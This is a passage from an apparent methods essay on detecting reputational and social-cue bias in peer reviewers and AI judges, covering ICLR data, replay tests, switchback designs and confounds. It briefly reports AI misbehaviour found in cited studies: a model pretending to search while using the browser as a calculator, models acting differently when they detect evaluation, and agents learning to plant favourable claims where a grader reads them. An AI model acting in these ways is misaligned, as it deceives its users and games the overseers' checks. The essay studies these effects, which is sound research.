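Ratings rise with reputation even in the blind group, presumably because authors at leading institutions write better papers on average. Reviewers who know the names may add a bonus for reputation. If paper quality rises with reputation at the same rate in both groups, the difference between the slopes measures that bonus, much as a difference-in-differences would. The slopes differ by 0.021 points per tier, so the estimated bonus is about 0.19 points over the nine steps from the lowest tier to the highest.

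The result depends on how author reputation is measured. Averaging the authors' reputations gives the strongest result, although a reviewer who looks at a list of authors is probably more likely to notice the most famous name than to form an average. If each p-value is multiplied by three to correct for running three tests, the result remains significant for the average (p = 0.024) but not for the most reputable author (p = 0.12).

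The split is also not strictly a natural experiment, because authors choose whether to post. If famous groups post only their best work while unknown authors post everything, the open slope will be steeper even if no reviewer looks up a name. The opposite habits would hide a real bonus, so the estimate is not necessarily the upper bound that Zhao and colleagues call it. They cite an earlier study of five years of ICLR by Zhang and colleagues, which found that early posting had a small effect on acceptance, similar at every level of reputation. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for using preprints to mark visibility, but it also counts against their main result, because a reputation bonus should make early posting help famous authors more than unknown ones.

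The link with reputation is strongest around the ratings that decide acceptance. When an open paper's most reputable author is one tier higher, the paper is 2.5 percentage points more likely to average at least 4.5, but only 0.3 points more likely to average at least 7. This resembles the Bundesliga, where referees favoured home teams mostly when a penalty was disputable. However, far more papers have ratings near 4.5 than near 7, so the same small bonus for every paper would also produce this pattern.

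The public ratings for ICLR 2026 date from before the reviewers' discussion, because the organisers reset every score to its state at that point. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) therefore treats them as first-round scores, whereas Zhao and colleagues mistakenly describe them as final, meaning that they date from after the authors' replies and the discussion. The difference matters because in 2025 reviewers raised 30% of ratings during the discussion and lowered 1.5%. First-round scores have the advantage that they can't reflect the later leak of names, but they also can't show whether a well-known name helps authors win over a sceptical reviewer.

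### The same paper with a different author line

Each of the five AI models rated each of the 600 papers four times, once with no author line and once each with a low-, middle- and high-reputation author. The high-reputation author was "a senior researcher well known in the field, with over 100,000 citations", and the low-reputation author was a less established researcher with few publications. Ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points from the low-reputation to the high-reputation author for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

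Authors' choices can't explain this increase, because the paper stays the same. Extra text is also an unlikely explanation, since both versions have an author line. The size of the increase is less certain. For the same default setup, Zhao and colleagues report an average gap across the five models of 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another. The larger figure fits the individual results better. Ratings rose by 0.5 points for Opus 5 and by 0.2 to 0.6 for three other models, so the average should be about 0.3 or more if GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings stayed level. They would have to have fallen by roughly half a point for the average to be 0.18.

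It is harder to say whether the models gave reputation too much weight, because reputation does predict ratings. In the blind group, papers from the top tier scored about 9 × 0.050 = 0.45 points higher than papers from the bottom tier. A judge that knew only the institution could reasonably expect a gap of that size, though ICLR's rules forbid using the institution to judge a paper. The more of the paper a judge reads, the less it should need to rely on reputation. The models' gap was 0.39 points when they read only the abstract and 0.32 when they also read the introduction, but it was still 0.32 when they read the full main text. This suggests that they were not merely using reputation to fill in what they couldn't see, but it is not conclusive, because the full text may not have helped them judge the papers better.

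Zhao and colleagues regard the AI result as consistent with the human one, but only the direction of the two effects can be compared, not their size. Reviewers might find the authors' names on a preprint, while the prompt states that the author is famous. If a quarter of the reviewers of open papers knew who the authors were (an invented share), the 0.19-point difference would mean that those reviewers gave a bonus of 0.76 points. If all of them knew, the bonus would be 0.19. Without the actual share, nobody can tell whether people or AI models react more strongly.

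Some of the papers may also have been in the models' training data. Zhao and colleagues argue that this would affect all versions of a paper equally, but a model that recognises a famous group's paper may discount a line that calls the author little known. The experiment would then understate the effect of reputation.

### Affiliations have a smaller effect

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the authors' names from ten recent papers in the journal *PNAS*, and GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of them. They then reworded the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer do so.

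They then attached invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious public universities nearby. With 40 names, 4 universities, 10 papers and 50 repetitions, each question produced 80,000 answers. A less prestigious university lowered the quality score by 1.0% when GPT-4o-mini acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. It also raised the share of recommendations to reject from 6.7% to 7.2%, but this result is fragile (p = 0.045 before correcting for the many tests). The papers had already passed peer review, so few were close to rejection, and affiliation might matter more for weaker ones.

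Howell and colleagues give more prominence to their finding that naming any author reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. However, the comparison group has only 500 anonymous answers, so 1.7 points amounts to eight or nine rejections.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) concludes instead that author identity has no influence. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, rated 165 ICLR 2026 papers. Qwen's average was 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with invented, unprestigious ones, and Pixtral's averages were 7.13 and 7.08. These differences are 0.8% and 0.7% of the score, about the same as Howell and colleagues found. The two studies therefore differ mainly in statistical significance, which is easier to reach with 80,000 answers.

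In four of the five models that Zhao and colleagues tested, reputation changed ratings by several times as much, roughly 4 to 11% of a typical rating of 5.5. One likely reason is the stronger cue. Another is that Alharbi's models gave nearly every paper about the same score, and a model that hardly distinguishes good papers from bad ones may not react much to the author either. Papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected, with an average score of 3.4, still averaged at least 7.0 from both models.

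Alharbi also points out that, for accepted papers, the public file is the version the authors revised after the reviews. An AI judge that reads it may be rating a better paper than the human reviewers did, which weakens any comparison of AI and human ratings. The revision doesn't affect comparisons between two author lines on the same file.

### Reviewers or area chairs?

At ICLR, an area chair reads the reviews and decides whether to accept the paper, so seeing an author's name could affect that decision too. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) compared borderline papers with equal reviewer scores from conferences up to 2025. Among papers with a preprint, the acceptance rate was 3.4 percentage points lower for those without an author from a top-25 institution, compared with a gap of 0.2 points among papers without a preprint.

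They analyzed only papers within half a standard deviation of the acceptance threshold, and found the gap in the chairs' decisions but not in the reviewers' scores. Scores in such a narrow band can't differ much between groups, so the analysis could easily miss a small bonus from reviewers. The finding may therefore be compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result, although the two seem to conflict.

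Chairs may also have seen real strengths that the scores missed, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked how the papers did later. If chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' accepted papers should have done better than the rest. Instead, they had fewer citations. This does not prove that the chairs were fair, because prestige itself attracts citations. The test also would not detect chairs using reputation as an accurate guide to quality.

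The gap was 2.8 points at ICLR 2026 and was statistically significant in a permutation test (p = 0.033), unlike the pooled gap from earlier years (p = 0.27). Ibrahim and colleagues consider this the strongest single piece of evidence that the gap is real. However, resetting the scores changed what the gap measures. In earlier years, a reply that convinced a reviewer raised the score, so comparing papers with equal scores already accounted for the reply. In 2026, it could influence only the chair's decision. If authors at leading institutions write more convincing replies, the 2026 gap would be wider even if chairs ignored names.

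### The leak of November 2025

On November 27, 2025, the organisers learned that a bug in OpenReview, the website that handles ICLR's reviews, had revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. About two hours later they heard that a data set on more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the conference's total, was circulating. Someone also posted reviewers' names in public comments on 600 papers. In its response, ICLR reported possible collusion between authors and reviewers, and said that outsiders had harassed, intimidated and tried to bribe reviewers. In a retrospective in March 2026, ICLR added that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores.

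The leak was almost the reverse of matches played in empty stadiums, because people who had been judging anonymously suddenly faced others with a stake in the verdict. A researcher could have compared score changes for papers in the leaked data with those for other papers at the same stage. The other papers would be essential as a comparison because, as Arbuzov and colleagues found, reviewers raise many scores during the discussion anyway.

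The organisers froze the reviews the same day, and the next day they restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion. They had good reason to go back that far, since ICLR had received reports that people might have been exploiting the bug since November 11. But the reset also removed from the public record any score changes that reviewers had made under pressure, which a study of social pressure would need as its outcome.

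Researchers can't use the decisions in place of the scores. ICLR gave every paper a new area chair so that people who wanted to influence a decision wouldn't know whom to approach. It asked the new chairs to infer how the discussion would normally have ended, which amounts to correcting for the pressure a researcher would want to measure. The organisers later found that acceptances followed the reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. This suggests that these measures worked, but it doesn't suggest that the pressure was harmless.

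Even with the deleted scores, it would be hard to find reviewers unaffected by the leak. According to ICLR, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. If the leak had covered 45% of papers at random, a reviewer with four papers would have had about a 9% chance (0.55⁴) of having none of them in it. A reviewer whose name leaked through one paper might become more cautious about the other three. Other conferences would not be a clean comparison either, because the bug exposed identities at many of them, according to *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, a statement from NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference.

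The leak also weakens the comparison between papers with and without a preprint for the 2026 decisions, because authors' names had circulated for many papers without a preprint two months before the chairs' decisions came out.

### How many reviews AI wrote

Some ICLR reviewers let AI write their reviews, so the public record might also contain evidence about AI judges, and the amount depends on how many reviews AI wrote. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 15,899 reviews, or 21%, and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Pangram sells the detector used for these estimates, but the detector did well in two checks. It classed none of the conference's 2022 reviews as fully AI-generated. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) collected 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-written,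 and Pangram had flagged 50 of them as fully AI-generated.

Neither check covers the hardest case, in which a person judges the paper and an AI model rewrites the review. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these reviews from fully AI-written ones by looking at ideas as well as wording. AI models tend to make similar points about a paper, while people make more unusual ones, so the detector compares the claims in a review with those in several AI-generated reviews of the same paper. On a sample of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, it classified 5% of the reviews as fully AI-written, compared with 24% for Pangram's detector.

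The lower figure more closely reflects who judged the paper, which is what matters here. It may be somewhat too low, because the detector missed about a quarter of AI-written reviews in a test that allowed one false alarm per 1,000 reviews. Reviews with more AI text also gave higher ratings, which Emi takes as a sign that reviewers had left the judgment to the AI as well as the writing. That would support a higher figure, but lenient or hurried reviewers may just be more likely to use AI.

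Even the higher share is too small for AI-written reviews to explain the preprint result on their own. If 21% of the reviews were AI-written and people gave no reputation bonus, the AI-written reviews would need a bonus of 0.19 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.9 points between the lowest and highest tiers. With a share of 5%, they would need almost 4 points. The largest increase in the 600-paper test was 0.6 points, even though the prompt stated the author's reputation. A model reviewing an anonymous file doesn't have the authors' names unless it recognises the paper or searches for it. The preprint split is therefore mainly evidence about human reviewers.

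## Which referee designs can be used on AI judges

Most referee designs exist because nobody can make a referee judge the same tackle afresh. Each has a counterpart for AI judges, but replay is usually a more direct test. The table also includes random assignment, where a company sends each item to a randomly chosen judge model.

| Referee design | Event in an AI pipeline | Records needed | Main assumption | Would replay do better? |
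|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty stadium | A prompt field with someone's opinion disappears | Verdicts before and after, the date, the hidden opinions | Without the change, the gap between favoured and unfavoured items would have stayed the same | Yes, if the judge still runs and the prompts survive |
| Shared stadium | The same judge sees a different group's opinion | Whose opinion each prompt contained | Both groups comment on similar items | Yes, by changing only the name of the group |
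| Injury time | A grader can add discretionary points near a pass mark | Points per criterion, the pass mark, the cue | Work just below and just above the mark deserves similar discretionary points | Yes |
| Crowd size | The number of opinions in the prompt varies | The number, direction and text of the opinions | Items with many opinions are otherwise like items with few | Yes, by showing some or all of the opinions |
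| Pitch tracking | The prompt starts to say that people will audit the judge's verdicts | Verdicts with and without the notice, correct answers | Nothing else changes with the notice | Yes for the notice, no for the audits themselves |
| Random assignment | Each item goes to a randomly chosen judge model | The assignment rule, the exact model version, the cue | The assignment does not depend on the item | Yes, by sending every item to every judge |

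### Hiding an opinion from the judge

Suppose a cheap model labels each of an agent's runs "pass" or "fail", and a grader reads the label before giving the final verdict. One day an engineer removes the label from the grader's prompt to save money. The cheap model keeps running, so the log still has a label for every run. These are invented pass rates for the grader.

| Cheap model's label | Label shown | Label hidden | Change |
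|---|---|---|---|
| "Pass" | 90% | 86% | −4 |
| "Fail" | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Gap | 50 | 34 | −16 |

This is the closest equivalent of an empty stadium, with the two labels in place of the home team and the visitors. Showing the label widened the gap by 16 points. The other 34 points are not evidence of influence, since a cheap model that is often right will tend to agree with the grader anyway. The overall pass rate would be a poor measure. If three quarters of the runs had a "pass" label, the overall rate would not have changed, because 0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × 12 = 0.

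A general change in the grader's strictness cancels out, as it did with yellow cards. This matters because deployed AI systems change a lot from week to week. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The median variation during a single model's use was larger than the median difference between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation.

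No published study appears to have applied an empty-stadium design to the logs of a deployed AI judge. A search of arXiv papers posted since June 2025 found none, though one may have appeared elsewhere, and companies may have run such studies privately. The closest match was the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, who showed judges the same answers with and without peer responses. They controlled what the judges saw, so they didn't need a natural experiment.

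### Other groups, more opinions and the pass mark

The shared-stadium design is easy to copy. Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI judge to settle refund disputes, and the prompt includes a comment from either a buyers' forum or a sellers' forum. In the logs, the two forums probably comment on different disputes, but a researcher can replay the same dispute and change only the name of the forum. Both prompts are then equally long, so the comparison needs no placebo text. But it measures only how much more weight the judge gives one group than the other, so a judge that defers completely to both would show no difference.

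Logs are also a poor guide to the effect of crowd size, because people comment most on controversial items, which are often close calls where a judge is easiest to sway. A researcher can instead take an item that attracted eight comments and replay it with one, two, four or all eight. Eight comments may contain more arguments than one, so the researcher should also replay the item with a single comment repeated eight times. Comparing this version with the one containing all eight original comments shows how much the additional arguments matter.

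Injury time takes more work to translate. Suppose an essay needs 50 points to pass, and the grader awards up to 90 for specific criteria and up to 10 for overall impression. A note in the prompt says that earlier reviewers thought the essay should pass. An essay with 46 points for the criteria needs help, while one with 52 passes anyway. If the note makes the grader look for a way to pass the essay, it should add more impression points in the first case:

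bias = points the note adds just below the mark − points the note adds just above it

The subtraction removes any general increase in impression points. The grader should mark the specific criteria in a separate call without the note, or the note may raise those marks too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that when an LLM marks different aspects of an essay in a single call, the marks partly reflect one common impression, and that separate calls halved this effect.

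*QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of AI judges on university-level mathematical proofs, suggests that graders have some discretion near a pass mark. The judges often described substantial flaws in a proof but still gave it a passing or overly generous score. Asking for a simple pass or fail did not remove the leniency. A social cue could affect how a judge turns its written criticism into a score, but nobody appears to have tested this.

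### Telling the judge that someone will check

Baseball's pitch tracking suggests a different kind of test, in which the researcher adds a second piece of text that might protect the judge from the cue. As in the experiment that warned GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier scores, each item needs four prompts, with and without the cue and with and without a notice that people will audit the judge's verdicts:

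effect of the notice = verdict shift with the notice − verdict shift without it

If a reviewer's "fail" lowers the pass rate by 10 points without the notice and by 4 points with it, the notice prevents 6 points of the drop (−4 − (−10) = +6). Prompts without the notice should contain placebo text instead.

Gupta and colleagues ran the closest existing test. Their judges became more lenient in many cases after reading about the consequences of their scores, but no prompt told the judge that someone would check its verdicts. One prompt called the evaluation "a critical safety audit", but this meant an audit of the models under evaluation. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models change their wording when the prompt describes an evaluation by human researchers, but a judge can write more formally and still give the same verdict.

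Replay can measure the effect of the notice but not of real audits. A company that audits its judge will probably act on what it finds, by rewriting the judge's instructions or choosing another model. To measure the whole effect, researchers would have to compare verdicts from before and after the audits began, and preferably make the same comparison for a similar judge that nobody audited.

### Assigning items to different judges

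Companies that use several judge models often split the work among them. If they assign items at random, each judge gets items of the same average quality, so differences in average scores reflect the judges. These differences can be large. Sunkavalli had 12 LLMs from four providers score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the average scores of the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. The judges ranked the essays about equally well, with correlations to the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so the usual check of correlation with human scores would have missed the difference in strictness.

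Severity is different from susceptibility to a cue. The statistical model that Guerra and colleagues fitted to their ratings has a separate term for each. In simplified form:

tendency to give a high rating = α × (quality − severity) + γ × cue

Here α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and γ is how strongly it reacts to the cue. If all items come with the same cue, the last term is constant for each judge, so we cannot separate it from the judge's severity.

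| | Pass rate without cue | Pass rate with a "fail" note | Verdict shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 60% | −20 |
| Judge B | 55% | 55% | 0 |

A company that attaches a "fail" note to every item sees only the middle column of figures. Judge A looks slightly more lenient than Judge B there, and nothing suggests that A is the one that gives in. If the company also randomized which items get the note, it could estimate all four pass rates. Replay is better still, because every judge can assess every item with and without the note. Sunkavalli's study used a similar grid of judges and essays, without social cues, and needed about 110,000 calls, far more work than any panel of people could do.

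Random assignment is more useful for studying what happens after a verdict. Suppose students can revise an essay that fails. Students randomly assigned to a strict grader will fail more often, although their essays are no worse. If they also revise more often, and the graders differ in nothing else that students notice, failing must have caused the extra revisions. Replay can't show this because students don't react to the replayed verdicts.

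A model update also changes the judge, but for every item at once. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the average score changed in all five, by up to 133 points. A school that switched grading models between two years could mistake such a change for a sharp decline in its students' writing. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each update would have detected four of the five changes. Logs should record the exact model version with each verdict.

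### When replay is enough

Replay is enough if the judge is still available, the company stored the full prompt, and the question is about the judge's verdict on fixed content. For example, a bank that wants to know whether a colleague's comment changes its AI judge's assessment of a stored loan report can run the judge on the report with and without the comment. Old logs would add little except a realistic selection of reports.

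Some companies save money by asking a judge to assess several items in one prompt. *Judged in Company* (2026) found that the verdict on an item then depends on the other items. If a researcher replays an item alone and gets a different verdict, the change may be due to the absence of the other items. The log therefore has to include the whole batch in its original order, along with the system prompt and the model's settings.

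Even after the files and databases are restored, a tool-using grader chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one, so an early change can make the rest of the stored record useless. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly such records go out of date by having another model take over partway through AI agents' software repairs. When the switch came early, the new run matched the old record for only 3 to 8% of the remaining steps.

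This was a small pilot with two Qwen models that were repairing software, so the percentages may not apply to graders, but the underlying problem would. If a researcher inserts a reviewer's note halfway through a grader's investigation, the grader might run different commands from then on, so the researcher can't reuse the later tool results and has to let the investigation continue live. The pilot suggests that this is feasible. When Gonuguntla repeated the recorded commands in a fresh environment, they reproduced the state at the switch exactly in 707 of 708 cases.

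The pilot also shows why replay needs a repeat baseline even with settings that should remove randomness. Gonuguntla set both models to always choose the most likely next word. When each model continued its own work from the same point, the smaller one still departed from the original run more than 90% of the time, and the larger one about half the time. The way the software ran the smaller model probably caused its departures, so a judge's repeat baseline may change when its provider changes servers.

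Experimenters can also invent cases whose correct verdict they know. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which tested LLMs on legal decisions, used experiments instead of real cases partly for this reason. The correct outcome of a real case is often debatable. The more sympathetic party may also have the better case, and nobody can vary the law and the sympathy separately to tell which one affected the verdict. In the experiment, sympathy had no effect on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or four other models, and GPT-5 followed the law in every decision.

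### When a natural experiment adds something

An AI judge can become unavailable at short notice, and researchers can then study only its logged decisions. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English halves of the study and ran the English half without it. Outsiders also can't query a closed judge, such as a platform's private moderation model. But if the platform publishes its decisions and stops showing user reports to the model, they can compare decisions from before and after the change.

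Sometimes researchers can run the judge but can't fully reproduce the environment it works in. Williams and colleagues took stored ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next response, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after its release. For one kind of misbehaviour, using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. The main cause was the difference between the replay environment and the real one. With a perfect copy, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

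They also had some success imitating tools they could not restore. A second model made up the tools' replies, and a third tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones. At first, the simulated runs fooled the third model only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the second model could consult the original conversation, the code and earlier tool replies. A good imitation may therefore be possible for an AI judge with common tools, but researchers should check it by replaying old items unchanged and comparing the new verdicts with the logged ones.

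A judge might also recognise a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether various records came from tests or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. On this and two related measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones. This is a reason to replay stored items instead of inventing new ones, and it weakens the argument for using natural experiments to avoid recognition.

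The figures come from chatbots, though, and adding a cue to a replayed item makes it slightly artificial. A sentence about what 90% of people believe would look odd in most companies' prompts. A real reviewer's note from another item would stand out less. Natural experiments avoid this problem because the judge received every prompt in ordinary use.

### When the judged systems adapt

The case for evidence from real use is strongest when people or AI systems change their work in response to the judge. Replay keeps the old work and changes only the judge's prompt, so it can't include their reaction. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses an invented example to show that this reaction can reverse a result. An old and a new chatbot both succeed with 90% of routine emails, but the new one succeeds with 70% of difficult emails and the old one with 30%. The new chatbot also writes better routine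 emails, which encourages its users to try difficult ones.

| Second request | Old chatbot | New chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the old chatbot's requests | 83.3% | 87.8% | +4.4 |
| Each chatbot's own requests | 83.3% | 72.2% | −11.1 |

The new chatbot is at least as good as the old one at every task, but its success rate in use is lower because eight in nine of the second requests it receives are difficult, compared with one in nine for the old one. Both figures are correct, because replay compares how well the chatbots do the same work, while a live test measures the success rate the company will see.

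The same can happen with a grader. Suppose a developer stops showing it the agents' own summaries of their work, and the pass rate falls from 70% to 62% on replay. If the grader's verdicts also train the agents, they may learn to do the work more carefully, or to put the same favorable claims in a file that the grader still reads. Either change would raise the pass rate again, so the rise alone would not show whether the work had improved.

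Li proves a limit on how far the two kinds of result can differ, which helps to decide whether replay will do. Applied to the grader, it becomes:

difference between live and replay effect ≤ share of runs that change type × range of pass rates

The range is the new set-up's pass rate on the easiest type of run minus its pass rate on the hardest. Suppose these rates are 95% and 20%, a range of 75 points, and replay shows an 8-point fall in the overall pass rate. If adaptation changes the type of at most 5% of runs, the live effect can differ from the replay effect by at most 3.75 points, so the pass rate will still fall in live use. If adaptation could change the type of up to 20% of runs, the limit is 15 points, and the pass rate might rise instead. The share of runs that will change type is hard to know in advance. Li suggests estimating it from earlier model releases, and warns that grouping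 runs too coarsely will make it look too small.

### Switching a cue on and off

A company that controls its judge's prompt can run a switchback experiment instead of waiting for an accidental change. It shows the cue in some periods and hides it in others, choosing the periods at random. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) traces the idea to agricultural experiments of the 1930s and 1940s. The design is useful to transport and delivery platforms because a price change for one customer can affect the others, for instance by changing how many drivers are free.

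The company should randomise each item separately if the judge's verdicts don't affect later items. Switching whole periods makes sense when items are connected, as when agents see the grader's feedback and adjust their next attempt, but it makes the experiment much smaller. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a taxi platform that sets one of two fares at random for each block of 1,000 requests. After 20,000 requests, the platform has only 20 independent assignments. A company that tests a grader this way would also have to count blocks rather than verdicts.

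The effects of one period can also carry over into the next. After a day with a grader that saw their summaries, agents may still write long summaries in their first attempts the next day, even though the grader no longer sees them. Longer periods give such effects time to fade but allow fewer comparisons. Liu and Zhong deal with carryover by leaving out the start of each period. If the effects last for 200 items, a company with 20 blocks of 1,000 items loses a fifth of its data but can still use every block.

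Carryover that lasts for more than 1,000 items weakens the test far more. The company then has to join neighbouring blocks into pairs and use only the pairs in which both blocks had the same condition, which leaves 5 of 10 pairs on average. Liu and Zhong's test compares the result with every way chance could have assigned conditions to these five pairs, and there are only 2⁵ = 32. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/32, or about 0.03, however large the effect and however many verdicts each block contains.

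The company should also keep the schedule secret. Liu and Zhong's method assumes that a future switch doesn't affect present behaviour, but developers who know that the grader will start ignoring summaries on Monday might hold some runs until then or rush to submit them earlier.

If the company has several separate teams, each with its own grader, it can switch the graders at different times and gain more assignments. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) covers this case, but it assumes that the units barely affect one another. That assumption would fail if the teams shared an agent. None of these designs works if the grader's verdicts permanently change the agent through training, because the carryover never ends. In that case, the company would have to train separate copies of the agent, some with the cue in the grader's prompt and some without.

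### Combining replay, a small randomised test and logs

It is often hard to tell cause from correlation in large logs. For example, reviewers may write notes mainly about runs that look suspicious, so runs with notes would fail more often even if the grader never read the notes. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which users choose their own AI model and then rate its answers. It proves that replay and a small randomised test are together enough to estimate how well each model would do. Logs can then make the estimate more precise, but they can't replace the randomised test.

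Their method suits questions about what people do with a verdict. Suppose a company wants to know whether reviewers' notes lead to more appeals against its AI judge. Replay shows that the judge fails 30% of items with the note and 20% without it. A small test that adds notes at random shows that people appeal against 40% of fails and 5% of passes. With these invented figures:

appeals with the note: 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 15.5%

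appeals without the note: 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 12.0%

The note therefore adds 3.5 appeals per 100 items. (The full method estimates the appeal rate for each kind of item and verdict instead of using one average.) The calculation assumes that the note affects appeals only through what the judge returns, so it would fail if people could read the note themselves.

Old logs might contain thousands of appeals and help to estimate the 40% and the 5% more precisely. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six estimators, four of which combine the logs with the randomised data, and none was best in every setting. Their performance depended heavily on the size of the randomised test and on how closely the patterns in the logs matched the outcome of interest. Their proof covers only single, unconnected uses of a model. If people learn from one verdict and submit different work the next time, the company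 again needs a live test or a switchback.

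## Confounds, worked through one example

Suppose a company has two teams that build AI agents, and one grader that passes or fails the agents' work. For team A's tasks, the grader's prompt contains a field with earlier reviewers' verdicts, which are usually favourable. Then a software update accidentally deletes this field. The prompts for team B's tasks never had it. The company and all its figures are invented.

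| Pass rate | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 70% | 58% | −12 |
| Team B | 60% | 57% | −3 |
| Gap (A minus B) | 10 | 1 | −9 |

If whatever lowered team B's rate by 3 points also lowered team A's by 3, the missing field accounts for the other 9 points of team A's drop. The company has kept its old prompts, so it also replays 1,000 of team A's tasks from before the update. The grader passes 70% of them with the field and 65% without it, so only 5 of the 9 points come from the grader's reaction to the field. The other 4 come from changes in the work or from other events that affected team A more than team B.

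The 9 points could still be right. Team A's developers may also have read the reviewers' verdicts and used them to fix mistakes before the grader saw the work. If so, losing the field made the work worse, and 9 points is the full effect of losing it. If the 4 points come from something unrelated, such as a difficult new customer, 9 points overestimates that effect.

### Where the other 4 points could come from

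A change in the mix of tasks could explain the change in the overall pass rate. Suppose the grader, without the field, passes 75% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones. If 20% of tasks are hard, it passes 65% overall. If 28% are hard, it passes 61%. The company can check this by comparing pass rates within each difficulty level, as long as somebody recorded the difficulty before the grader gave its verdict.

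It is harder to find out whether the agents did the same tasks less well, because the grader may misjudge old and new work differently. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested unchanged judges on successive versions of agents that repair software. A judge's mistakes would cancel out of the comparison if it were equally generous to both versions, but often they did not. Intervals based only on the judges' verdicts contained the true difference between versions in 80% of cases. Intervals based on running the code for 80 random pairs of tasks contained it in 94% of cases, but they were about 15 points wide. To narrow them to 8 points, the company would need roughly 280 pairs.

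The grader itself may also have changed. If a new version is equally strict with both teams, the change cancels out, but if it gives lower scores to long reports like those from team A's agents, it biases the comparison. Sunkavalli found that every new version shifted the average essay score, and tried to correct this by calibrating each judge on essays that people had already scored. A change of judge alone had produced an apparent decline of 133 points between two groups of students, which calibration reduced to 0.1. Using 30 to 100 such essays removed most of the error that calibration can remove. Some error remained because judges also score individual essays differently, which correcting the average doesn't fix.

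The company can check for version drift by replaying the old prompts with the field intact. Today's grader passes 70% of them, the same rate recorded in the logs. If it had passed only 67%, 3 of team A's 12 points would have come from the new version.

If the grader did not become stricter, team B's 3-point fall probably came from team B's tasks. Subtracting those 3 points from team A's fall is right only if tasks became harder throughout the company. If the cause was specific to team B, the missing field and its side effects might account for all 12 points of team A's fall, and replay would leave 7 of them unexplained.

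Earlier months can show how far to trust the comparison. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) gives bounds that depend on how much the two groups had already diverged before the event:

effect = estimate ± *k* × earlier change in the gap

Here *k* is the maximum size of the confounding after the event, as a multiple of its size before. Suppose the gap between the teams had changed by 2 points in an earlier period, when nobody changed the field. With *k* = 1, the effect lies between 7 and 11 points, and with *k* = 2, between 5 and 13. The company can't estimate *k* from the data, so it has to decide whether anything unusual happened around the time of the update. The bounds also leave out sampling error.

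### Who gets the cue

The update deleted the field by accident, which helps. If managers had removed it because team A's reviewers were passing too much poor work, the pass rate would probably have been unusually high then and might have fallen even if the field had stayed.

Selection also affects comparisons between individual tasks, because reviewers choose what to comment on. Even careful experimenters can end up comparing different items. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. When they reworded the instructions for some of the hiring requests, the models seemed to penalise Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But in that subset, the applications with Black names happened to be weaker, averaging 2.96 compared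 with 3.39. On applications that both groups shared, the rewording changed the gap by only 0.01 or 0.02 points.

One solution is to separate the label from the text it describes. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied the source shown to judges independently of the text's real source. In an analysis excluding the two judges that barely distinguished between texts, the coefficient was 0.47 (p < 0.001) for the displayed label and 0.08 (p = 0.29) for the real source. The texts were meant to be of equal quality, so the second coefficient mainly confirms that the matching worked.

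When researchers can't assign the cue, they can compare verdicts on the same item. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) looked at papers that had received both human and LLM-assisted reviews. The LLM-assisted reviews gave higher ratings, by 0.34 points for papers written with an LLM's help and 0.24 points for other papers. Paper quality can't explain either figure, since both reviews concern the same paper. Reviewers who use an LLM may be more lenient to begin with, but that should raise both figures equally, so it wouldn't affect the 0.10-point difference between them. That difference is weak evidence of favouritism (p = 0.058), and it applies only to papers that got both kinds of review.

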